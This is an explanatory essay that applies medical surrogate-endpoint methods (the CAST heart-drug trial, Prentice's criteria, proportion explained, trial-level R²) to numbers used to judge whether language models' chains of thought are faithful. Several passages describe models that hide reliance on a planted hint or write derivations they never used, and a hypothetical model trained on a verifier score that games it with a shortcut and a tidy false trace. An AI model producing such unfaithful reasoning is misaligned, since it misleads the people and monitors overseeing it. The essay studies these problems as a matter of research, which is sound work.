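# Validating measures of chain-of-thought quality as medicine validates surrogate endpoints

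## Chains of thought, faithfulness and surrogate endpoints

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Some models write one because they are prompted to think step by step, others because they were rewarded for it in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues give an example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm.

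Researchers often judge traces by numbers that are easy to compute: the length of the text, the amount of arithmetic in it, or the score from a verifier, which is a model or program that grades a trace or its steps. Similarly, regulators often judge a drug by a laboratory reading such as cholesterol, called a surrogate endpoint, because waiting to see who survives takes years. Some surrogates have served patients well, but others have helped bad drugs reach the market, and statisticians have developed tests to tell the good ones from the bad. With some adjustment, the same tests apply to numbers computed from a trace.

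### Why people read traces, and why they end up counting

A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word or word fragment it produces. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that writing is the practical way round that limit, because the model can record a partial result, condition on it, and continue for as long as the problem requires. If the model uses the text as working memory, the text should contain information about the computation. People therefore read chains of thought to check answers, find out why a model went wrong, and catch misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

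Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that nothing forces a chain of thought to match the process that produces the answer, however. Checking whether they match is also hard. Many companies keep their models' weights private, so outsiders cannot examine the internals. Even with the weights, the results may be inconclusive. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran seven analyses on the internals of an open model whose answers shifted when the prompt cited an expert, and could not isolate a compact mechanism for the shift. Human judgement is slow and noisy, whereas a word count needs no expert and gives the same result every time. In the same paper, two people graded a model's analyses of software vulnerabilities and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance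 and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Four properties that come apart

The final answer is the easiest thing to check, but a correct answer is weak evidence about the steps. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which the model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 cm, later adds 13 cm to the other two sides without noting the change, and still reaches the correct perimeter of 30 cm.

Nwadike and colleagues define valid steps as those that obey the rules of the subject and agree with one another and with the conclusion. The original triangle trace meets this definition, but the one with the stray 16 does not.

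A faithful trace reflects the information and steps that the model relied on to reach its answer. If a false hint in the prompt gives the sum of the three sides as 32 cm, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the trace is unfaithful. If the model had written that it was taking the sum from the prompt, the trace would have been faithful and the answer still wrong. A trace can also be unfaithful when the answer is right. For example, a model that has memorised the perimeter of this triangle, which is common in textbooks, could write out a flawless derivation that it never used.

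Then there is the trace from which an observer can predict behaviour. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measure this with a second model, the predictor. The predictor sees a question and the first model's answer, and guesses how that model will answer a similar question. It does this once without the trace and once with it. If its accuracy is *a*₀ without the trace and *a*₁ with it, the score is

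(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the trace delivers. One model in the study, Olmo3-7B, predicted diabetes from patient records. It answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the rest, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. Anyone who read one could guess the next case, and the score was 76.7%. The researchers then trained the model to keep to a length target. Its traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the score fell to 11.8%.

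Part of that fall has nothing to do with the text, because a model that answers the same question differently on different tries is hard to predict, however accurately each trace records its own run. Lewis-Lim and colleagues still use the score as their measure of faithfulness, reasoning that nobody can observe the computation directly. That is reasonable, but a fall in faithfulness in their paper may not mean the same thing as one in another paper.

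### The medical terms

The standard American definitions of "biomarker" and "surrogate endpoint" come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health. A biomarker is a characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal process, a disease process, or the body's response to an exposure or treatment. The definition excludes measures of how a person "feels, functions, or survives." A surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol level, is a substitute in a clinical trial for a direct measure of those three things. Researchers use it because they expect it to predict benefit or harm.

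The glossary has no entry for "true endpoint," the phrase statisticians use for the outcome that matters in itself. The nearest entry is "clinical outcome." The glossary grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data. A validated surrogate has strong evidence that an *effect* on it predicts a specific clinical benefit, and regulators may rely on it only in a defined context. Changing the reading therefore has to go with changing the outcome, and it is not enough that patients with better readings live longer.

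### Which property is the true endpoint?

Few people need persuading that survival matters. Writers on chains of thought have not agreed on their equivalent.

Nwadike and colleagues want traces to be both faithful and valid, but hold that validity most directly supports claims about reasoning ability. A sound proof is evidence that a system can do mathematics, whatever internal process produced it. Barez and colleagues care about what happens when people rely on the explanation. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the trace will debug the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues also define "faithful" more strictly than usual, requiring correct procedure as well as an accurate account of the decision. By this definition, the model that openly copied a wrong sum from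 the prompt would not count as faithful.

Safety researchers often want a different property, monitorability, which means that a monitor (a person or another model) can detect a particular behaviour from what the model writes. According to Li and colleagues, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that monitorability is the key property for watching a model while it runs, and Tomek Korbak and colleagues described faithfulness tests as proxies for it. On that view, faithfulness is already a surrogate for monitorability, so a number used in place of faithfulness is two steps removed from monitorability.

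How much this matters depends on how often traces have one property without the other in practice, and Li and colleagues offer two cases. In the first, a jury of three OpenAI models graded a model's security analyses using the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human grade on 42% of the held-out cases, while always guessing the most common grade would have matched 53%. Yet there was some evidence that the written steps were connected to the model's computation, because suppressing an internal signal associated with spotting a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. In the second case, a monitor correctly identified all 22 answers as swayed or not swayed by an expert's endorsement, but the faithfulness of the traces remained unsettled. Neither case is decisive, because the suppression result is right at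 the edge of statistical significance and a rule that looked only at the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. Still, they make it hard to assume that evidence for one property carries over to the other.

In a discussion of surrogates, faithful reasoning has the best claim to be the true endpoint because nobody can check it directly. Outcomes that are easy to measure don't need a surrogate. Anyone with the answer key can mark an answer, a calculator can check a line of arithmetic, and a monitor's verdicts can be compared with known cases. But choosing faithfulness as the endpoint creates a problem that medicine mostly avoids. A medical trial can count deaths, while studies of traces usually have to compare one imperfect measure of faithfulness with another.

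### Two ways to make the comparison

The Surrogate Science Project promotes the study of proxies in high-stakes decisions across medicine, business and AI. Its examples of surrogacy problems include the faithfulness of chains of thought "as a proxy for internal computations". In this example, the whole chain of thought stands in for the hidden computation. The project mentions the idea in one sentence without developing it, and the work it features concerns biomarkers and drug development.

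The other comparison is narrower. A feature of the trace, such as its length or its verifier score, stands in for faithfulness when someone judges an intervention: a new prompt, a new training method, a new version of the model. This is much closer to what the glossary means by a surrogate endpoint, which belongs to a trial of a treatment. A whole trace that someone reads for signs of trouble is more like a monitoring biomarker, the kind a doctor measures repeatedly to follow a patient's condition. (The glossary covers only medicine, so both matches are extrapolations from it.)

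The two surrogates need to be distinguished because "faithfulness" means something different for each. When the trace is a surrogate for the computation, faithfulness is how well the surrogate works, but when length is a surrogate for faithfulness, faithfulness is the outcome. One surrogate can also work well when the other doesn't. A model's traces might be faithful nearly all the time, while their length doesn't help identify the exceptions. Or most traces might be unfaithful, while some easily computed measure identifies the faithful ones fairly well.

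Several recent papers make the narrower comparison, but for outcomes other than faithfulness. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) treats the scores that one language model gives another's output as surrogate metrics. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes scores for how an AI agent went about a task as surrogates in the clinical sense, and tests some of them. The agents wrote tests for software bugs, and the outcome was whether each test responded correctly to the real fix, which neither the agent nor the scoring model had seen. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) asks when a company can release a change to an AI product based on offline scores alone, and treats each change as the counterpart of a clinical trial. The table extends this scheme to faithfulness, which Schultzberg does not do.

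| In medicine | In the study of traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | One question, with the trace the model writes for it | The triangle problem |
| Treatment | An intervention on the model or its prompt | Training that rewards short traces |
| Surrogate endpoint | A trace measure: any number computed from the trace and used to judge the reasoning | Length in words |
| True endpoint | Faithful reasoning | Whether the trace reflects the steps the model relied on |
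| Trial | One comparison with and without the intervention | The trained and untrained model on the same questions |

The analogy with medicine is inexact in places. One advantage is that researchers can put the same question to both versions of a model, whereas a patient who dies on one drug cannot try the other. The bottom row obscures a disadvantage, which is that one comparison counts as only one trial, even if it covers ten thousand questions.

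### Three uses of a measure

To help someone decide whether to trust the reasoning in a single trace, a measure needs individual-level association, meaning that it predicts faithfulness from one trace to the next. Yan and colleagues test at this level, taking one record of an agent's work at a time. They sensibly ask what the score adds once the visible result and the cost of the run are known. Scores from models of up to 14 billion parameters added nothing the study could detect, while those from a 32-billion-parameter model added a little.

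Comparing interventions requires trial-level association, meaning that across many past interventions, changes in the measure predict changes in faithfulness. A developer needs this evidence to judge whether a rise in a verifier score after a change in training means that faithfulness rose too. Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can satisfy a standard patient-level criterion within every intervention and still give no information about which way the outcome will move in the next one. This could happen if higher scores strongly predicted better outcomes in half of all interventions and worse outcomes in the other half. Schultzberg also proves that trial-level association does not guarantee patient-level association. Trial-level evidence is harder to gather because each intervention supplies only one data point, however many traces it produces.

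Developers rely on a measure most heavily when they use it as a training target, rewarding the model for scoring well on it. Schultzberg's method assumes that the next intervention comes from the same population as the past ones. Training directly on the measure puts that assumption in doubt, because the model may find ways to raise the score that no earlier intervention produced. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to write shorter traces under 15 combinations of model and method. The prediction score fell significantly in 11 of them, while a monitor's ability to detect outside influences on the answer mostly remained. A developer's verdict on that training would therefore depend on which endpoint they had picked.

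Drug developers face a milder form of the same problem because they choose compounds for their good results in laboratory and animal tests. *ATHENA* (Narayan, 2024), a proposal on the Surrogate Science Project's site for better decision tools in drug development, cites 16 cancer drugs that targeted the IGF-1 growth-factor pathway. All 16 had favourable preclinical data, but all failed after a combined 183 trials in patients.

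## Heart rhythm drugs: a surrogate improved and more patients died

Those 16 cancer drugs failed in trials, before doctors could prescribe them. But encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, were already popular when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that they more than doubled the death rate in a group of patients doctors hoped to protect.

### Why doctors trusted the surrogate

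Many people who survive a heart attack go on to have premature ventricular beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients often don't notice them, but DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cite research linking more frequent extra beats to a fourfold higher death rate. James Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that the beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped. It was natural to suspect that the beats themselves were dangerous, and that a badly timed one could set off a fatal rhythm.

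Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats very effectively, and patients tolerated them better than older drugs. US regulators had approved them for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats looked harmless. According to Maloney, advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' known ability to cause new rhythm disturbances. By April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. No earlier trial had shown that drugs of this kind prevented deaths, but most doctors expected them to.

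### How the trial worked

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST. A pilot study of about 500 patients had confirmed that encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed extra beats, and had found no major toxicity. The main trial began enrolling in June 1987.

Patients first wore a portable heart monitor for at least 18 hours. The sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, lists the entry requirements: at least six extra beats an hour, no more than mild symptoms, and an ejection fraction (the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out) of 0.55 or less. The limit was 0.40 for patients whose heart attack was at least 90 days earlier.

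Everyone who qualified then took one or more of the three drugs, in random order, until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. Patients who got worse or couldn't tolerate the drugs left the trial at this stage. Of the 2,309 patients who had started this stage by the end of March 1989, 1,727 (75%) responded. The investigators then randomised these responders to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

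The order of these steps makes CAST a clean test. When a drug trial disappoints, the drug's defenders can usually argue that it failed to do its job in too many of the patients. In CAST, the surrogate had already improved in every patient who reached randomisation, so the trial compared continuing an apparently effective treatment with stopping it. The selection should also have favoured the drugs, because it excluded people who reacted badly in the first weeks.

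The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients and look for a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. They chose a one-tailed test, which can detect only benefit, partly because they thought no monitoring board would let a trial run long enough to prove harm. Before enrolment began, CAST's monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory threshold for harm. DeMets and Friedman write that the board did not expect to need the harm threshold.

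### What happened to the patients

When the board first saw results in September 1988, there had been 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. The members did not know which group was taking the drugs, and they judged 22 deaths too few to act on. By April 1989, the results had crossed the threshold for harm, although only 15% of the expected events had been recorded, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

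The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on the two drugs, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). Fatal arrhythmias and cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common on the drugs. The final analysis, published in 1991, added late reports and a few more patients. DeMets and Friedman reproduce its breakdown:

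| Cause of death or cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Doctors resuscitated seven of the 63 and one of the 26, so the deaths themselves numbered 56 and 25.

Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, so tracking these instead of deaths would not have revealed the problem. CAST patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress later had about a third fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, even after adjustment for heart function and other differences. The patients who responded probably had healthier hearts to begin with, but a doctor who saw them live longer could easily have credited the drug.

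Patients on moricizine had been doing slightly better than those on its placebo, based on very few events, so the trial continued with that drug alone as CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the investigators sought patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks. They also added a placebo group to the run-in. In CAST, everyone had taken an active drug during that period, so the investigators had nothing to compare the seemingly high death rate with. In the first two weeks of CAST-II, 17 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 who were not taking it.

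The board stopped CAST-II in the summer of 1991. The longer phase had shown no benefit, with 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence against moricizine therefore comes mostly from patients' first exposure to it. That evidence also suggests that the original trial may have missed some of the harm from the other two drugs, because it began counting events only after the run-in.

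### A marker of risk and a lever on the outcome

A marker of risk identifies the patients who are in danger, but treating the marker doesn't necessarily change the outcome. Extra beats were a good marker, and doctors had assumed that reducing them would also reduce the risk.

Extra beats probably predicted death because they were a sign of damaged heart muscle, which suppressing the beats does not repair. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe how abnormal muscle can both produce extra beats and provide a path for a dangerous rhythm. Ejection fraction captures only part of that damage, which may be why the beats still predicted death among patients whose hearts pumped equally well.

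That would explain a useless drug, but not a lethal one. Encainide and flecainide block the channels through which sodium enters heart cells, and this slows the electrical impulse that drives each beat. Normally the impulse dies out, because the cells it has just passed through need time to recover before they can fire again. Around a scar, however, it can travel in a loop and arrive back after the cells have recovered, and then it keeps circling. Lane and Tinker give the condition for this, which in plain terms is

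speed of the impulse × recovery time of the cells < length of the loop.

Slowing the impulse makes the left-hand side smaller, so that shorter loops can sustain a circling rhythm.

This is one proposed mechanism, and there is also evidence that the drugs are most dangerous when the heart is short of blood. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* compares CAST patients by type of heart attack. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after non-Q-wave attacks (named for a mark missing from the electrocardiogram) but by only 1.7 after Q-wave attacks. The paper attributes the difference to poor blood supply rather than to scarring. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that in dogs, flecainide provoked lethal rhythms during an acute loss of blood supply, at concentrations that patients ordinarily reach. In dogs with healed heart attacks, disturbing the rhythm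 took about 20 times as much. The two explanations are compatible, and CAST did not establish whether one or both account for the deaths.

Beta blockers, by contrast, improved survival after heart attacks, apparently without suppressing the extra beats. *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) reported a trial of implanted defibrillators in 196 patients with earlier heart attacks, weak hearts and short bursts of rapid beats. The device leaves ordinary extra beats alone and shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm when one starts. Patients who received it lived longer.

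Suppressing extra beats may have saved some patients in CAST while the drugs' other effects killed more. The trial measured only the net effect, so it doesn't show that suppression does no good. DeMets and Friedman say that suppression "may be important but is clearly not sufficient." *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning from CAST for people with an earlier heart attack and a weak heart, but objects that doctors extended it, without direct evidence, to patients with other heart diseases, whom CAST had not studied.

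### Four ways a surrogate can fail

In 1996 DeMets and another statistician, Thomas Fleming, published five diagrams showing how a disease, a treatment, a surrogate and a true endpoint can be connected. DeMets reprints them in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, and Fleming explains them with examples in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). In the most favourable diagram, the disease and the treatment both affect the true endpoint only through the surrogate. Ross Prentice had put a similar requirement into statistical form in 1989. The other four diagrams show how a surrogate can fail.

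Fleming and DeMets wrote about medicine, so the examples with traces below are hypothetical extensions. In these examples, whatever makes a model's traces unfaithful takes the place of the disease.

A surrogate may lie off the causal path and correlate with the outcome only because both depend on something else. Fleming gives the example of HIV transmission from mother to baby. Mothers with more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to pass on the virus, but raising the count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy does not prevent transmission. Similarly, suppose hard questions make a model write longer traces and also force it to work out the answer in the text. Longer traces would then be more faithful on average, but telling the model to write more about easy questions would lengthen its traces without making them more faithful.

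Sometimes a surrogate is on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. An antibiotic can clear resistant bacteria from a patient's gut but leave them on the skin, so the risk of a bloodstream infection falls by less than you would predict from gut samples. Similarly, a model's traces might be unfaithful because it both invents calculations and conceals its use of hints. If training stopped only the inventing, any measure based on the calculations would exaggerate the improvement in faithfulness.

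A treatment can also work without changing the surrogate. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune systems kill bacteria poorly. Fleming and his colleagues considered judging the drug gamma-interferon by its effect on bacterial killing, which would have spared half the children a year of placebo injections, but decided to count infections instead. Infections fell by 70% while bacterial killing did not change, so relying on the surrogate would have led them to reject a good drug. Similarly, a prompt that got a model to admit when it had copied an answer could look useless if judged by the length of the chain of thought, since the admission might take one short sentence.

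In the remaining diagram, the treatment affects the outcome by routes that the surrogate does not capture. Fleming puts CAST here and gives another example from patients with kidney failure, who often have too few red blood cells. Among patients taking the drug Epogen, at both the standard and high doses, each 10-point rise in the red-cell percentage was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised the percentage by nearly 10 points, so deaths should have fallen by at least a quarter. Instead, they rose by 30%, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

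Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. Training a model for a high verifier score could raise the score but make the model's chain of thought less faithful, if the model learned to pick its answer by a shortcut and then write a tidy derivation that it had not used.

Because these side routes depend on the treatment, a surrogate that worked for one drug can fail for the next. Fleming says that reductions in LDL cholesterol came to predict better survival with statins. Torcetrapib, given with a statin, lowered LDL and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, but the trial ended early because more patients taking it were dying.

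## The statistical tests for a surrogate

Prentice published his conditions for checking a surrogate against trial data in April 1989, the same month CAST's board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. Statisticians have been revising and replacing those conditions ever since. Their formulas, with small variations, use *Z* for the treatment (1 for those who get it, 0 for those who don't), *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the true endpoint.

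A single hypothetical example can show how all of the medical tests apply to traces. Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 questions with and without a prompt that asks a model to show all its arithmetic. Suppose also that the developer has some way of knowing which traces are faithful.

| | Traces | Faithful traces | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt, arithmetic visible | 300 | 240 | 80% |
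| Without the prompt, no arithmetic | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| With the prompt, arithmetic visible | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| With the prompt, no arithmetic | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The prompt raises the share of traces with visible arithmetic from 30% to 90%, but the share of faithful traces falls from 66% to 58%. In both arms of the comparison, traces with arithmetic are 20 percentage points more likely to be faithful than traces without it. A developer who knew only about this association and the increase in arithmetic would wrongly expect the prompt to improve faithfulness.

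### Prentice's criteria

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) defined *S* as a surrogate for *Y* if a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on *S*" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on *Y*".

Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, so Prentice looked for conditions that researchers could check in one data set. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set them out as four:

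1. The treatment affects the surrogate: *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*).
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint: *f*(*Y* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*Y*).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: *f*(*Y* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*Y*).
4. Given the surrogate, the true endpoint is independent of the treatment: *f*(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*Y* | *S*).

Here *f*(*Y* | *S*) means the distribution of outcomes among people with a given surrogate reading. The fourth condition does most of the work. Once you know a patient's reading, learning which treatment the patient took should tell you nothing more about the outcome. To see why this matters, write the outcomes in one arm as an average over the possible readings:

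*f*(*Y* | *Z*) = Σ *f*(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) × *f*(*S* | *Z*).

If condition 4 holds, the treatment can change the right-hand side only by changing how common each reading is. A treatment that has no effect on the surrogate therefore has no effect on the outcome.

The arithmetic prompt meets the first three conditions. It changes both visible arithmetic and faithfulness, and across both arms combined, 65% of traces with visible arithmetic are faithful, compared with 57.5% of those without. But it fails the fourth because, among traces with visible arithmetic, 80% are faithful without the prompt and 60% with it, so two traces that look the same by this measure deserve different amounts of trust.

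That result rules out visible arithmetic as a surrogate only for this prompt, because Prentice's definition depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one in a trial of cholesterol drugs. A surrogate also fails if the treatments affect the outcome in ways that bypass it, as the drugs in CAST did. Tumour shrinkage, for example, cannot stand in for survival if one chemotherapy has deadlier side effects than the other.

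This is hard to achieve. Prentice gives the example of breast-cancer screening trials that count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. Otherwise, screening could save some of them without affecting the surrogate. But the definition must also be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women who meet it have the same risk of death from the disease. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that pass, and cited a large prevention trial in which improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not bring the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

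The criteria also have statistical problems. Condition 4 requires that there be no difference between the arms, and a small trial can easily miss a difference that exists. Condition 2 requires a clear effect on the true endpoint, but a researcher who has already shown one has little need for a surrogate.

A surrogate with more than two levels can mislead even when the data are perfect. Buyse and Molenberghs describe a hypothetical treatment that moves 200 of the 300 patients in the middle of three surrogate categories to the extremes, 100 to each. The outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients in the three categories, whichever treatment they take, so the overall rate stays at 56%. Condition 4 holds exactly, but a test based on the surrogate would detect an effect even though the outcome rate hasn't changed. This can't happen with a yes-or-no measure such as visible arithmetic.

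The most serious objection is that the criteria describe associations and give little evidence about causes. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that comparing people who happen to have the same reading is different from setting the reading by experiment. In the arithmetic example, of the 900 traces that show arithmetic under the prompt, at least 600 are for questions on which the model would otherwise have shown none. Comparing the 60% for these 900 traces with the earlier 80% therefore compares different sets of questions, and the prompt may not have changed how faithful the model is on any question where it already showed its arithmetic.

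### The proportion explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, replaced the pass or fail of condition 4 with an estimate of how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. Let *β* be the effect of the treatment on the true endpoint, and *β*ₛ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, that is, among people with the same reading. The proportion explained is

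PE = 1 − *β*ₛ / *β*.

PE is 1 when the surrogate captures the whole effect, because *β*ₛ is then zero, and 0 when the adjustment makes no difference. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for PE is above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

This calculation was applied to a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine in 3,806 middle-aged men. In the placebo group, 8.8% of the men had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% of those on the drug. Adjusting for cholesterol after one year reduced the drug's estimated effect from −0.26 to −0.13 on the log-odds scale, so cholesterol seemed to explain 50% of the benefit, but the confidence interval for that percentage ran from 7% to 591%.

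The interval is so wide because PE is a ratio whose denominator, the treatment effect, is usually small and uncertain. Freedman and colleagues recommend a treatment effect at least four times its standard error, which few trials find. Even with an effect that large, a surrogate that truly explains all of it would have only about a one-in-four chance of being shown to explain three-quarters.

A bigger sample would not rescue the arithmetic example. The prompt lowers faithfulness by 8 points overall, and by 20 points among traces with the same reading, so

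PE = 1 − (−20) / (−8) = −1.5.

The proportion of the effect apparently explained by visible arithmetic (PE) is −150%. On the log-odds scale it is about −170%, which is no easier to interpret. PE is negative because the prompt's total effect combines two effects in opposite directions. The prompt adds arithmetic to 60% of the traces, and arithmetic is associated with a 20-point advantage, which contributes 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The rest of the prompt's effect is −20 points, so the total is −8 points and PE is 12 / −8, or −150%.

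If the remainder had been −11 points, faithfulness would have risen by 1 point and PE would have been 12, or 1,200%. At −12 points, the total would have been zero and PE would have been undefined. PE is a proportion only when both parts have the same sign, which nobody can take for granted with a new surrogate. Values outside 0 to 1 also occur in real data. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) estimated that the time until ovarian cancer progressed explained 134% of a treatment's effect on survival.

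Buyse and Molenberghs had already identified a deeper difficulty. In a simple linear model,

PE = *γ* × *α* / *β*,

where *α* is the treatment's effect on the surrogate and *γ* is the association between surrogate and outcome within each arm. For the arithmetic prompt this is 0.2 × 60 / (−8), which is −1.5 again. The first factor describes how individual traces differ from each other, while the ratio *α*/*β* describes what the intervention did to the averages. A single number hides which of them is responsible for a good or bad result, so Buyse and Molenberghs proposed reporting them separately.

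### Patients and trials

Buyse and Molenberghs used the relative effect, RE = *β*/*α*, to link the averages. For the arithmetic prompt it is −8/60, or about −0.13, meaning that each 10-point rise in visible arithmetic went with a 1.3-point fall in faithfulness. This ratio is a weak basis for predicting the effect of the next prompt, because it assumes a straight line through zero and rests on a single data point.

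Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues therefore moved to many trials. Each trial *i* supplies one effect on the surrogate, *α*ᵢ, and one effect on the true endpoint, *β*ᵢ. In its simplest form, the trial-level measure is

*R*²(trial) = cov(*α*ᵢ, *β*ᵢ)² / [var(*α*ᵢ) × var(*β*ᵢ)],

which is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. The individual-level measure is

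*R*²(individual) = cov(*S*, *Y*)² / [var(*S*) × var(*Y*)],

calculated from patients after removing differences between trials and between treatments. Both run from 0 to 1. A surrogate is valid if both are "sufficiently close to one", though the paper sets no threshold.

The ovarian cancer data came from 1,194 patients in four trials. Four data points were too few, so the researchers treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 units. Time to cancer progression was a very good surrogate for survival, with a trial-level *R*² of 0.94 and an individual-level *R*² of 0.89. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, a patient's change in vision after six months was a poor surrogate for the change after a year, with a trial-level *R*² of 0.69 and an individual-level *R*² of 0.48, even though both changes were measured with the same eye test.

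The ovarian result is limited because all four trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the 50 units differ in patients and hospitals but not in treatments. Buyse and Molenberghs warn that even a validated surrogate is open to question when a new treatment works differently. A study of traces that ran one prompt on 50 sets of questions would have the same limitation. It could show that the prompt's effects on arithmetic and faithfulness are correlated across subjects, but a developer usually wants to know about a different prompt.

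Schultzberg's proofs, described earlier, establish that neither kind of association guarantees the other. The reason is that they depend on different sources of variation. Within the arms of the arithmetic example, the squared correlation between arithmetic and faithfulness is only about 0.03, so it is tempting to blame the wrong forecast on a weak measure. But a much stronger measure could fail in the same way. Suppose faithfulness were a score, and in every arm it equalled the trace measure plus a constant:

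*Y* = *S* + *c*.

The individual-level *R*² would be 1. But if each intervention also shifted *c*, its effect on faithfulness would be its effect on the measure, *S*, plus that shift. When the shifts are large and unrelated to the changes in *S*, the trial-level *R*² is close to zero. Comparing traces within an arm cannot reveal the problem, because they all have the same *c*.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose several prompts urge the model, with varying force, to work the problem out in its text. Across these prompts, every 10-point rise in visible arithmetic goes with a 2-point rise in faithfulness. Among the traces from any one prompt, however, whether a trace shows arithmetic depends on the model's style and is unrelated to whether it is faithful. Visible arithmetic would then be an excellent guide for choosing a prompt, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which of that prompt's traces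 to trust.

### The surrogate threshold effect

A trial-level *R*² of 0.94 doesn't show how large a drug's effect on the surrogate must be to predict a benefit in survival. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues used their ovarian cancer model to predict the effect on survival in eight of the 50 units. One was a complete trial of 274 patients, where the treatment's effect on the logarithm of time to progression was 0.25. The model predicted an effect of 0.17 on the logarithm of survival time, reasonably close to the 0.14 that the trial found. But the standard error of the prediction was 0.13, so the prediction was compatible with no benefit, as were the other seven.

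*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposes an alternative to *R*². The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the true endpoint. To find it, you fit a line to the past trials, draw the prediction limits on either side, and look for the point where the lower limit rises above zero.

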